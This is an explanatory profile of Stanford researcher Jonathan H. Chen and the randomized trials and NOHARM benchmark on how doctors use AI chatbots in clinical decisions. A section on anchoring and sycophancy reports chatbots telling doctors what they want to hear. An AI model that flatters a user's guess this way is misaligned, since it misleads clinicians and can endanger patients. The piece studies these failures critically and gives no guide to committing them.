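# Jonathan H. Chen on the safe use of AI chatbots in clinical care

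## Who is Jonathan H. Chen, and how has his view of medical AI changed?

Jonathan H. Chen is a physician and computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how doctors and AI systems make decisions. He holds a medical degree and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Irvine, and still treats hospital patients. California Telehealth Resource Center's *Jonathan H. Chen MD, PhD* lists him as an associate professor and as Stanford's Director for Medical Education in Artificial Intelligence. He also helps lead the ARISE Network, a group of academic medical centers that has run trials of AI in health care since 2024.

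In 2017 Chen co-wrote an essay warning doctors against expecting too much of AI. By 2025 he was comparing the arrival of AI chatbots to that of the internet. The two positions concern different kinds of AI, so they differ less than they seem to, but Chen did change his mind about some of what he believed in 2017.

The newer machines are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. One example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A chatbot is an LLM that a person uses by typing questions and reading replies. In a podcast interview, Stanford Department of Medicine's *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine* (2026), Chen called such systems "autocomplete on steroids" because, at the lowest level, they guess the next word. Further training, in which people pick the answers they prefer, makes the replies more coherent.

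Much of the research on chatbots in medicine uses vignettes, written summaries of a patient's case that test clinical reasoning. Researchers can give the same vignette to fifty doctors and a chatbot without putting a patient at risk. The stronger studies are randomized trials, which assign participants to different conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in results to those conditions. If doctors chose whether to use a chatbot, those who did might score higher just because they were younger or more motivated.

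### From programming to the hospital

Chen started college at 13, graduated from UCLA at 19 and went to work as a programmer. When the dot-com bubble burst, his employer laid off a third of its staff, including Chen. He found another software job but, as he told UC Irvine School of Medicine's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025), doubted that it would be a fulfilling career. He then applied only to programs that combined a medical degree with a doctorate, and insisted that the doctorate be in computer science.

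Chen's doctoral work applied machine learning and expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists) to organic chemistry, and produced teaching software that students used for more than a decade. He did not intend to practice medicine, but changed his mind during his student rotation in internal medicine, where knowledge had to lead to a decision. "Either you prescribe the medicine or you don't," he said in the Stanford Department of Medicine interview.

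Chen did his residency at Stanford and joined the faculty in 2017. Stanford Computational Medicine's *Chen Lab* describes his field as clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors on choosing tests or treatments.

### The 2017 essay

Chen wrote the essay with Steven Asch, a Stanford physician, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it that June. It was about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Chen and Asch placed the field at the "peak of inflated expectations", a phrase from the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle chart. On the chart, a new technology climbs to a peak of excitement, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs a gentler "slope of enlightenment".

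Chen and Asch were writing amid a lot of hype about medical AI. Earlier that month, the investor Vinod Khosla had said he could not imagine why a human oncologist would add value, as Fierce Healthcare (2017) reported. Chen and Asch considered the contest between doctors and machines "largely irrelevant", a phrase quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Stanford Doctors Urge Realism Towards Machine Learning*. They cared whether patients got better care, and they doubted that accurate predictions would be enough to improve it.

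After the essay was published, Chen explained the doubt in a Healthcare Analytics News interview, *Stanford's Jonathan H. Chen on Predictive AI, Medicine, and Hype*. One of the first inspirations for the essay was an email exchange about a new score that predicted which children in intensive care would die. His correspondents thought the score was valuable, but Chen asked whether it would save any of the children.

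Suppose the score is perfect and flags five children out of a hundred. The flags don't help if the staff already knew those five were dying, or if no treatment can help them. Even if a treatment exists, the score doesn't identify it, because it predicts only what happens under the usual care. The score saves a child only if the flag leads someone to do something different that works. Chen compared predictions that don't lead to such a change to predicting that the sun will rise, which he can do with certainty but can't affect.

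Chen and Asch also doubted that adding more old records would solve the problem. They put the half-life of clinical data at about four months. Taken literally, this means a record keeps only an eighth of its value after a year. They cited Google Flu, which tried to track influenza through web searches, as a cautionary example. Flu is an annual event, so a year of searches, even millions of them, is in effect a single data point.

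They proposed using algorithms for less ambitious predictions. For example, they considered it reasonable to use a model to predict whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years, but not the date it will happen. Chen was blunter in the interview, where he called it mathematically impossible for an algorithm to predict the day a person will die. He thought sorting patients into the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth was "very doable" and would help hospitals direct scarce care.

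Even so, Chen and Asch wanted to judge computers against the care patients actually receive rather than wait for flawless machines. They wrote that doctors routinely overestimate patients' life expectancy by a factor of three. Doctors also misjudge what a positive screening test for a rare disease means. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the test will flag about 51 of every 1,000 people, only one of whom is ill. A program that calculated such probabilities correctly could improve on ordinary practice even if it were far from perfect.

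Chen told Healthcare Analytics News that he was hearing "very smart people" at Stanford buy into promises they did not understand, and he feared a backlash once those promises failed. He had in mind the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when disappointment followed an earlier wave of enthusiasm, and the letdowns after stem cells and the Human Genome Project. He believed even then that AI had "huge potential for medicine", and a backlash would make it harder to fund long-term work, including his own. He saw the beginnings of a backlash in the falling-out between the MD Anderson cancer center and IBM over IBM's Watson system, though he liked IBM's vision.

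Chen said the enthusiasts had skipped the "last mile of implementation". When an algorithm identifies a patient as having a high risk of death, somebody has to see the result and know what to do about it. Then the doctor must explain a change of treatment to the patient and the nurse, the patient must take the medicine, and someone has to check later whether it worked. Chen called the analytics "almost the easy step" by comparison. In one of his examples, a model correctly predicts that homeless patients will return to the hospital, but the prediction does not provide what they need to stay out of it.

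### Order recommendations and the 2019 chapter

Chen's own research in these years was more about decisions than forecasts. Some of it adapted the recommender systems used in online shopping. In medicine, such a system uses what a doctor has done so far for a patient to find similar past cases, then suggests the medicines, procedures and consultations that doctors ordered next. *ClinicNet*, a recommender from 2020, made more accurate suggestions than checklists that hospital committees had written by hand.

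However, accuracy here means only that a recommender predicts what doctors will order, and doctors can order the wrong thing. The next step was therefore to test one with physicians. The ARISE Network's publications include a 2020 randomized trial in which physicians used a recommender called OrderRex on simulated cases. The trial took place well before ChatGPT and had the same basic design as the chatbot trials that later made Chen's group known.

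Chen also took the 2017 argument to a policy audience. As first author, he wrote a chapter with three colleagues for *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a report edited by Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues (2019) for the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the United States on health. The chapter was republished as *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022). Chen and his colleagues wrote that one of the greatest near-term risks was AI's failure to meet inflated expectations, rather than serious unintended harm, and that the greatest of all might be a backlash.

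The chapter contains a better example than the intensive care score of how a sound prediction can mislead. Researchers had built a model to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. The model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. A hospital that acted on the model would have withdrawn that treatment and could have killed people, whereas the children's score was at worst useless.

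Chen and colleagues were conservative about what computers could do. They expected narrow systems to transform many areas of medicine within a decade, but thought general AI would "remain elusive for the foreseeable future". They listed complex reasoning, judgment, empathy and counseling among the skills that near-term AI was unlikely to displace. They also thought people and machines could accomplish together what neither could alone, and cited a breast cancer study in which a pathologist working with an algorithm outperformed either one alone.

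### After GPT-4

Then Chen saw a preview version of GPT-4, a general-purpose program that could take on complicated, open-ended questions. He had spent years on systems to aid medical reasoning, and GPT-4 had "leapfrogged" much of what he thought possible. In the Stanford Department of Medicine interview, he recalled thinking "Holy smokes" and feeling that he needed to "throw away half of my research program". A year before that interview, he had used the word "rework" when speaking to UC Irvine School of Medicine, which is probably closer to what happened.

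In the research that followed, Chen continued to study what happens when doctors receive the tool. He told UC Irvine School of Medicine that this mattered more than how well a computer answered questions by itself. He expected encouraging results, and for years had repeated what specialists call the fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics, that a human with a computer will outperform either alone. The first serious evidence against that expectation came from a 2024 trial of diagnosis, in which access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores.

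It is fair to ask whether Chen has reversed himself. NEJM AI's *Medicine, Machines, and Magic* (2025), the description of another podcast interview, sets the 2017 warning beside the later studies and describes a discipline "learning humility at machine speed". Chen noted the awkwardness himself in 2026, saying that his most cited paper is the two-page one about machine learning being overhyped. He added that there is hype now too, and that people treat AI a little too much like magic, but said, "here, I think this is real."

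Chen's estimate of what computers can do has clearly changed. In 2019, he and his co-authors expected them to lack complex reasoning, among other skills. By 2025, he was describing GPT-4 as equal to or better than physicians on difficult diagnostic and management problems. He and Asch had dismissed as irrelevant the question of how computers compare with doctors, but the comparison matters if a computer does as well without the doctor. Chen now says the results raise "uncomfortable questions" about the purpose of keeping a human in the loop.

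Chen also ranks the risks differently now. In 2019, he worried mainly that medical AI would disappoint. In 2026, he wanted researchers to establish that AI advice does not harm patients before asking whether it is useful, and he was surprised that nobody had yet brought a class action against technology companies over harmful medical advice. The shift makes sense because a risk score that nobody acts on can harm few people, whereas patients already ask chatbots about their symptoms.

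Chen's demand for evidence has not weakened. The ARISE Network runs randomized trials that can compare doctors alone, AI alone and the two together, a more rigorous design than Chen and Asch asked for in 2017. In January 2026 the network released a report on the state of clinical AI, with Chen among its four leaders. Stanford Department of Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026), which introduced the report, warned that separating lasting clinical value from hype "has become increasingly difficult".

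Chen is still concerned with putting AI into clinical use. When he first encountered ChatGPT, the first thing he wanted to do was connect it to the medical record, because doctors spend most of their computer time reading charts. Privacy, security and engineering problems slowed that work, and by his account Stanford had only "the first forms of it" in 2026. His reason for wanting the technology is also long-standing. The 2019 chapter emphasized the shortage of doctors, and the abstract of his November 2025 talk, Stanford AIMI's *AI in Medicine* (2025), again contrasts a global scarcity of medical expertise with unlimited need.

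The clearest sign of continuity is how Chen talks about AI agents, which are now attracting excitement. His working definition of an agent is a system that does things rather than just saying them, as a chatbot does. According to *Doctor + AI is worse than AI alone*, foundercoho's newsletter summary of an interview with him, Chen considers agents overhyped in the broadest sense because people ask for AI to solve their problem without understanding what it does. He also expects agents to disrupt health care. He drew a comparison to the dot-com bust, when he lost a job, noting that the internet changed the world even though Pets.com went to zero.

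## Do doctors make better decisions when they have a chatbot?

In most of the trials Chen has co-written, doctors scored higher with a chatbot than without one. The exception is the best-known trial, the 2024 trial of diagnosis. When the researchers also scored a chatbot working alone, it did at least as well as the doctors who used one. All the trials used written or filmed cases, so they measured the quality of doctors' answers, not what happened to patients.

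### The 2024 diagnosis trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023. About half were residents, who are still training in a specialty, and the rest were attendings, who have finished. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the physicians to use conventional resources, such as web search and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4, but received no training in how to use it.

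Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The researchers took these from 105 cases based on real patients, which an earlier team had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers avoided very rare diseases and cases with an obvious answer. They also replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away, such as "livedo reticularis", which they described as a purple, red, lacy rash.

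Goh and colleagues wanted to grade doctors' reasoning, whereas many earlier studies had measured only whether the doctor named the right disease. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from. Fifteen points were for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

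The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated a benefit of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with anything from a small loss to a moderate gain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, interprets the result as ruling out a large benefit but not as showing that the two conditions were equivalent. Doctors with GPT-4 finished each case about 80 seconds sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

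GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. This finding made headlines, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers ran GPT-4 three times on the six vignettes, which produced only 18 answers. They also used a prompt they had refined in advance, whereas the doctors had to improvise.

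GPT-4 also had help from the clinicians who had already interviewed and examined each patient, ordered the first tests and written up the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for letting LLMs diagnose patients without a physician's oversight.

### Why access made so little difference

Chen's explanation is that many of the doctors did not trust the chatbot or "didn't know how to use it". In the Stanford Department of Medicine interview, he recalled that a third of the doctors had never used a chatbot and another third had used one once or twice.

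The paper's table shows a more experienced group. Of the 50 doctors, eight had never used ChatGPT, six had used it once, and 21 used it more than once a month. If inexperience was the problem, those regular users should have gained the most from GPT-4. Their estimated benefit was 5 points, compared with −0.5 for everyone else, which fits Chen's explanation. But with so few doctors, the interval runs from −7 to 16, which is too wide to confirm or rule out that explanation.

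Perhaps the doctors typed short questions, as they would into a search engine, so GPT-4 never received the whole case. Another study from 2023, published as *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), kept the chat logs of 50 physicians who were answering questions about a patient with chest pain. Many pasted the case or the question into ChatGPT. Others asked narrower questions, such as whether a certain class of drug is used after a particular kind of heart attack.

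The chest pain study is also evidence that doctors don't generally distrust chatbots. Doctors were randomly assigned to watch a video of a patient who was either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the advice helped about equally and did not add to any bias. But the study had only one case, and no group of doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

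Chen has also pointed out that the rubric in the diagnosis trial rewards written explanation. He said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) that once doctors feel they have a diagnosis, they don't "waste time or space" explaining the steps. He added that experts often can't say exactly why they made a correct decision. A doctor who named the right disease, proposed the right tests and wrote nothing else would earn about five of the 19 points. GPT-4 writes out its reasons whenever asked, so part of its lead may reflect fuller answers rather than better judgment.

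The trial did not test any of these explanations. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, they remain hypotheses.

### Treatment decisions

Doctors did better at deciding what to do for a patient when they had GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2025) reports a trial with 92 physicians and five vignettes. Chen was one of the paper's two senior authors.

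Such decisions often have no single right answer. Suppose a scan of a hospital patient happens to show a two-centimeter lump in the upper lung, which is quite likely to be cancer. An immediate biopsy makes sense if the patient is unlikely to come back. A further scan might suit someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeat imaging might suit someone with a short life expectancy. The researchers revealed each case in stages, so that doctors had to revise their plans as they learned more.

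Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and doctors with conventional resources scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it. Stanford's own news story, *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025), reported that the chatbot outperformed doctors who lacked one. That comparison is less certain than the story implies, because its interval (−0.7 to 15.4) includes zero.

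These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that doctors did not know how to use LLMs. The treatment trial began within a day of the diagnosis trial and used the same model. Its doctors had only slightly more experience with LLMs (21% had used them once or never, compared with 28% in the diagnosis trial) and received only basic training, yet they matched GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the contrast between the trials could come from the task, the information available, the scoring or how doctors interacted with the model.

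The scoring may have exaggerated the benefit of GPT-4. Longer answers tended to earn more points, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit shrank to 3.7 points. Graders also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so doctors could copy in extra suggestions without lowering their scores. A separate check for dangerous advice was reassuring, as graders saw potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

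Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Chen told Armitage it is an open question whether the chatbot gave them ideas they would have missed or simply made them think for longer. The researchers suggested adding a group of doctors prompted to pause and reconsider without any AI. Chen's old belief was that a human with a computer beats either alone, but he said the trial "challenges us to think about that more critically".

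### Anchoring and sycophancy

A doctor and a chatbot can also mislead each other. Anchoring means sticking to a first idea, such as an early diagnosis, despite later evidence. In the Stanford Department of Medicine interview, Chen gave the example of a patient whom the emergency room sends upstairs with a diagnosis of heart failure. He guessed that this diagnosis is right 80% to 90% of the time. Sometimes the patient has pneumonia instead, and a doctor who has anchored on heart failure may be slow to notice.

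Now suppose the doctor tells a chatbot that the patient is short of breath and asks whether it could be congestive heart failure. According to Chen, the chatbot will probably reply that this is a good idea. The doctor then feels more confident, even though the chatbot has only repeated the doctor's guess. If the doctor had instead described the symptoms and asked for possible causes, the chatbot might have listed pneumonia.

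The chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, right or wrong, is called sycophancy. Chen traces it to the same training on people's preferences that makes the replies more coherent. Developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people picked. Because people like being agreed with, this training makes the model more agreeable as well as clearer, even if no developer intends it.

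Chen advises doctors to let the model assess the case before telling it what they think. But a doctor who reads the model's answer first may anchor on it.

### Who should go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Chen, compared the two orders. The trial used the same vignettes and scoring as the 2024 diagnosis trial. The researchers made GPT-4 a structured partner by writing detailed instructions, without retraining it.

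In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised those answers. The system was also supposed to produce a table showing where the doctor and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with the system.

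A synthesis like this may help because it shows where the doctor's assessment differs from the AI's. In the heart failure example, the doctor's list would contain heart failure and the AI's might contain pneumonia. The table would list the findings for and against each, and the doctor would have to look at both. This works only if the two assessments are independent, since the table would show no differences if the AI had copied the doctor's list.

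Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors in the AI-second group, before they saw any AI output. Their gain from 75% to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained by looking at the case again. The comparison between 75% and 85% does not have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned different doctors to the two groups.

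The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the scores of the doctors who worked with it. The trial also did not show that either order was better overall, but it was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than those in the AI-second group. When the AI went second, scores on those parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, so its advice sometimes made a doctor's answer worse.

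The researchers also found signs that the AI was anchoring on the doctors' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second. The system did not always follow the researchers' instruction to disregard the doctor's answers while forming its own view. A simple remedy would be to withhold those answers until the AI has finished its analysis, but the trial did not test this. The system also failed to display the synthesis in 10% of the cases where the AI went second.

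Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over 2024, and the comparison is reasonable because doctors without AI scored similarly in the two trials, 74% and 75%. But the doctors also differed in their experience with generative AI. About 8% of the newer group had never used it, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial's own table. Everett and colleagues give the 2024 figure as 32%, possibly because they divided the eight doctors who had never used it by the 25 in one group instead of all 50. The newer group also watched a live demonstration and had to use the AI. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to plain ChatGPT or the custom system would show how much the design contributed.

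### The 2026 crossover study

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, co-led by Chen, that measures how often AI advice could harm patients. The 2026 version adds a randomized study of 101 fully trained generalist physicians. The cases came from questions primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and the participants had to write a plan for each patient.

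This was a crossover study, meaning that every doctor worked under every condition. Researchers could compare doctors with themselves, so a few unusually good doctors in one group could not distort the result. Each doctor handled six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, with no AI tools;
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, at that time the strongest model on the benchmark when given similar instructions to the doctors';
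- any resource the doctor chose, including commercial medical AI.

Doctors wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The advantage looked larger when the researchers compared doctors who actually used AI with those who did not. That comparison is weaker because doctors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

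The assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 sent the GPT-5.4 assistant any messages, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans. The researchers reviewed the transcripts and found many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the doctors had left out.

The researchers then calculated how the doctors' plans would have scored if they had added all of the assistant's recommendations. The combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the assistant as they had used it, so the doctors must have contributed something the assistant missed. Chen could still be right about combining human and computer, though the doctors in the study did not achieve the higher score.

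Unfamiliarity with AI is a less likely explanation for the gap, because only two of the 101 doctors in the study had never used it and 47 used it often or daily. Lessons in writing prompts would do little for a doctor who already has a good recommendation on the screen and leaves it out. There is little direct evidence that training helps. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a 2026 study, found that doctors scored higher after a course on AI, but this was a before-and-after comparison of volunteers, who were probably keener on AI than most doctors.

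Some of the gap may again come from what doctors bother to write down. The program that graded the plans often counted a step as missing when the doctor implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which the doctors may not have seen as part of the job, although the instructions asked for a complete plan.

Better design is the more promising remedy, given Everett and colleagues' results. A system could, for instance, require the doctor to accept or reject each recommendation, which would make good advice harder to overlook. The doctor would still have to recognize the bad advice, though, and a feature meant to help can make that harder. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found that doctors were more likely to follow both correct and incorrect AI advice when it came with a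 supporting citation. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but doctors who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

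## How can an accurate chatbot still harm patients, and what testing does Chen want first?

A chatbot can outscore doctors on average and still give advice that would hurt a particular patient. It may make something up or leave out something the patient needs. A doctor is supposed to catch such mistakes, but people check less carefully when a system is usually right. Chen has spoken about all of these problems, and by 2026 he was talking less about chatbots making things up and more about them leaving things out.

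### Made-up answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement that an LLM has made up. Chen also calls it confabulation, the medical term for filling gaps in memory with false stories without meaning to deceive. In the Stanford Department of Medicine interview, he said he used to compare LLMs to people with Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that often causes confabulation. "It doesn't know what a lie is," Chen said of an LLM. Because an LLM predicts likely words, it can fill a gap in its knowledge with something that only looks like a fact. If a doctor asks for a reference, it might combine a real journal with a plausible title and the name of a researcher in the field.

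Chen now spends less time on hallucination because many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The doctor can then check the answer against those documents. Chen called hallucination "much less of an issue" than before, though not a solved problem.

An LLM can still misread a document it has been given. ChatEHR, Stanford's chatbot for patient records, loads the patient's record into the model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) examined 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote for clinicians in late 2025. Even with the record, the summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5). Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind.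 The researchers used another LLM to find the errors, so these rates are estimates.

It is less clear whether RAG improves medical advice overall. In the 2026 version of NOHARM, RAG systems built for clinicians outperformed general-purpose LLMs. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study with the opposite result. However, OpenAI had created one of that study's tests, and the general-purpose models may have been trained on similar questions. OpenEvidence, whose medical search tool was among those that did worse, called the data "contaminated".

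Many doctors are also still unaware that chatbots make up references, a problem Chen now spends less time on. In the JAMA+ AI podcast interview *Multiple Reasoning Models and the Future of AI Chatbots* (2025), he recalled telling 200 or 300 physicians about it. Some were shocked, although he considered it two-year-old news. He added that even OpenEvidence, which he finds powerful, can give different answers to the same question.

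### Why doctors stop checking

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it, often because the machine is usually right. In the same podcast, Ethan Goh, the ARISE Network's executive director, described the resulting paradox that as models improve, the harmful answers they still produce are more likely to reach a patient.

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 10 of every 100 cases, and a doctor who checks every answer catches eight of those errors. Two get through. The developer then cuts the errors to four per 100, and the doctor, reassured, checks only a quarter of the answers. Even if the doctor still catches 80% of the errors in the answers checked, about three get through, so the more accurate chatbot has made care slightly worse. But if the developer had cut the errors to one per 100, patients would be safer than they were at first, even if nobody checked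 the answers.

Chen does not expect doctors to check everything a chatbot tells them. He compares it to a specialist consultant, who gives a lot of advice that is mostly right. A doctor should look into advice to operate, because an unnecessary operation can do serious damage. But Chen wouldn't worry much about whether to give antibiotics for five days or seven, because the result will probably be about the same.

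Even doctors who know about the problem can fail to check a chatbot's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

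Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who received partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice also made physicians about 18 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

The trial is good evidence that training does not make doctors immune to bad advice. It is weaker evidence for the paradox, because doctors have no reason to grow complacent with a chatbot that is wrong half the time. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. An earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

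Goh favored designing products that direct a doctor's limited attention, for example by flagging the kinds of citations that are often wrong. Chen put more weight on feedback. He thought doctors could use these tools safely if they understood how the tools fail and occasionally saw a failure, though he conceded that he might be too optimistic about what education can do.

Chen's rule of checking what matters does not cover omissions, however. A doctor can apply it to an operation the chatbot recommends, but not to a test the chatbot never mentions.

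### Harm from leaving something out

An error of commission is harm from a wrong recommendation, while an error of omission is harm from failing to recommend something the patient needed. "Doing nothing doesn't mean doing no harm," Chen said in the Stanford interview. foundercoho gives two examples from its interview with Chen. In one, a patient mentions thoughts of suicide and the chatbot thanks the patient for sharing. In the other, a patient has symptoms that strongly suggest cancer and the chatbot offers only reassurance. Neither reply contains a false medical statement, but either could lead to a patient's death.

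NOHARM came about because Chen's group was building a prototype AI consultation service and wanted to know, before anyone used it, that it would not give dangerous answers. Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from doctors' questions to Stanford specialists in 2023 and 2024, ten for each of ten specialties. They changed incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients, and filled in some missing information.

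The researchers then listed actions an adviser might recommend in each case, including bad ones, by asking eight LLMs for suggestions and merging the duplicates. The list had 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

The ratings run from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 indicate actions of uncertain value. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two of them gave an action a 9 and the third gave it an 8, omitting it counts as moderate harm.

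A grading program compares each chatbot's plan with the ratings. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out antibiotics would be an error of omission, and including opioids for the pain would be an error of commission. The benchmark's cases are harder. In one, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to go ahead with a slower infusion and protective medicines, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer.

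In the 2026 version, the best model's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst model's in 24.6%. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. As a control, the researchers scored doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice.

The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models and reported a "number needed to harm", the average number of cases for each one with a severe error. It was 4.5 for the worst model and 11.5 for the best, which works out to severe errors in about 22% and 9% of cases. For recommending nothing, it was 3.5, or about 29% of cases.

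The best result fell from 9% to 2.9% in a few months, but the two versions' percentages are not comparable. The score for doing nothing worsened from 29% to 37%, and doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, so at least part of the change must come from the benchmark itself.

The control also looks less bad when all severe errors are counted. In the December version it made 29, while the two worst models made about 40 each, often several in the same case. Omissions dominate partly because of how the benchmark works. A program that picked actions at random made 64% of its severe errors by omission, compared with 77% for the real models. The models leave out important steps more often than chance would predict, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

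One possible remedy is to have a second model review the first one's plan. In the 2026 version, this helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. It worked better when the models came from different companies, probably because such models make different mistakes.

### Chen's claims about the benchmark

Chen has summarized NOHARM more strongly than its data support. In the Stanford interview, he said that harm "was not correlated with accuracy alone". But the December version of NOHARM found moderate correlations between models' safety scores and two general tests: 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Squaring these correlations shows that each test alone accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in safety. Most of the variation remains unexplained, which supports Chen's wider point that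 developers have to measure safety directly. His statement was more accurate for medical exams, since NOHARM found no significant correlation between safety and MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

He also said that even frontier models sometimes cause harm 10% to 20% of the time on such questions. In the December version, that range roughly describes all the models, not just the best ones. More importantly, no patients took part, and Wu and colleagues caution that the scores are not rates of real clinical events. The advice could injure someone only if a doctor or patient followed it without adding what was missing.

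### Safety first, then benefit

Chen wants chatbots tested in the same order as new drugs, and compared the process to "a clinical trial progression". Drug companies first give a new drug to a few people to see whether it is safe, then run larger trials to find out whether it works. Regulators keep watching for problems after approval.

NOHARM is an attempt at the first step, and the randomized trials on vignettes are a start on the second. The third step, measuring effects in real care, is a main focus of ARISE's *State of Clinical AI Report* (2026). In its foreword, Goh, Chen and Adam Rodman describe the most advanced systems as already powerful and call for safe and effective ways to bring them into care.

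Much of the published research cannot answer that question. According to the Stanford Department of Medicine story on the report, a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. High exam scores can also drop when the questions are changed slightly. In one experiment, researchers replaced the right choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning, but some leading models' accuracy fell by more than a third.

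Regulators often accept less testing than Chen's sequence would require. Stanford HAI reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized 258 AI medical devices in 2025, mostly through pathways that do not require new clinical trials. Of the devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomized trials. Few of these devices are likely to be chatbots, but randomized evidence appears to be unusual in medical AI generally.

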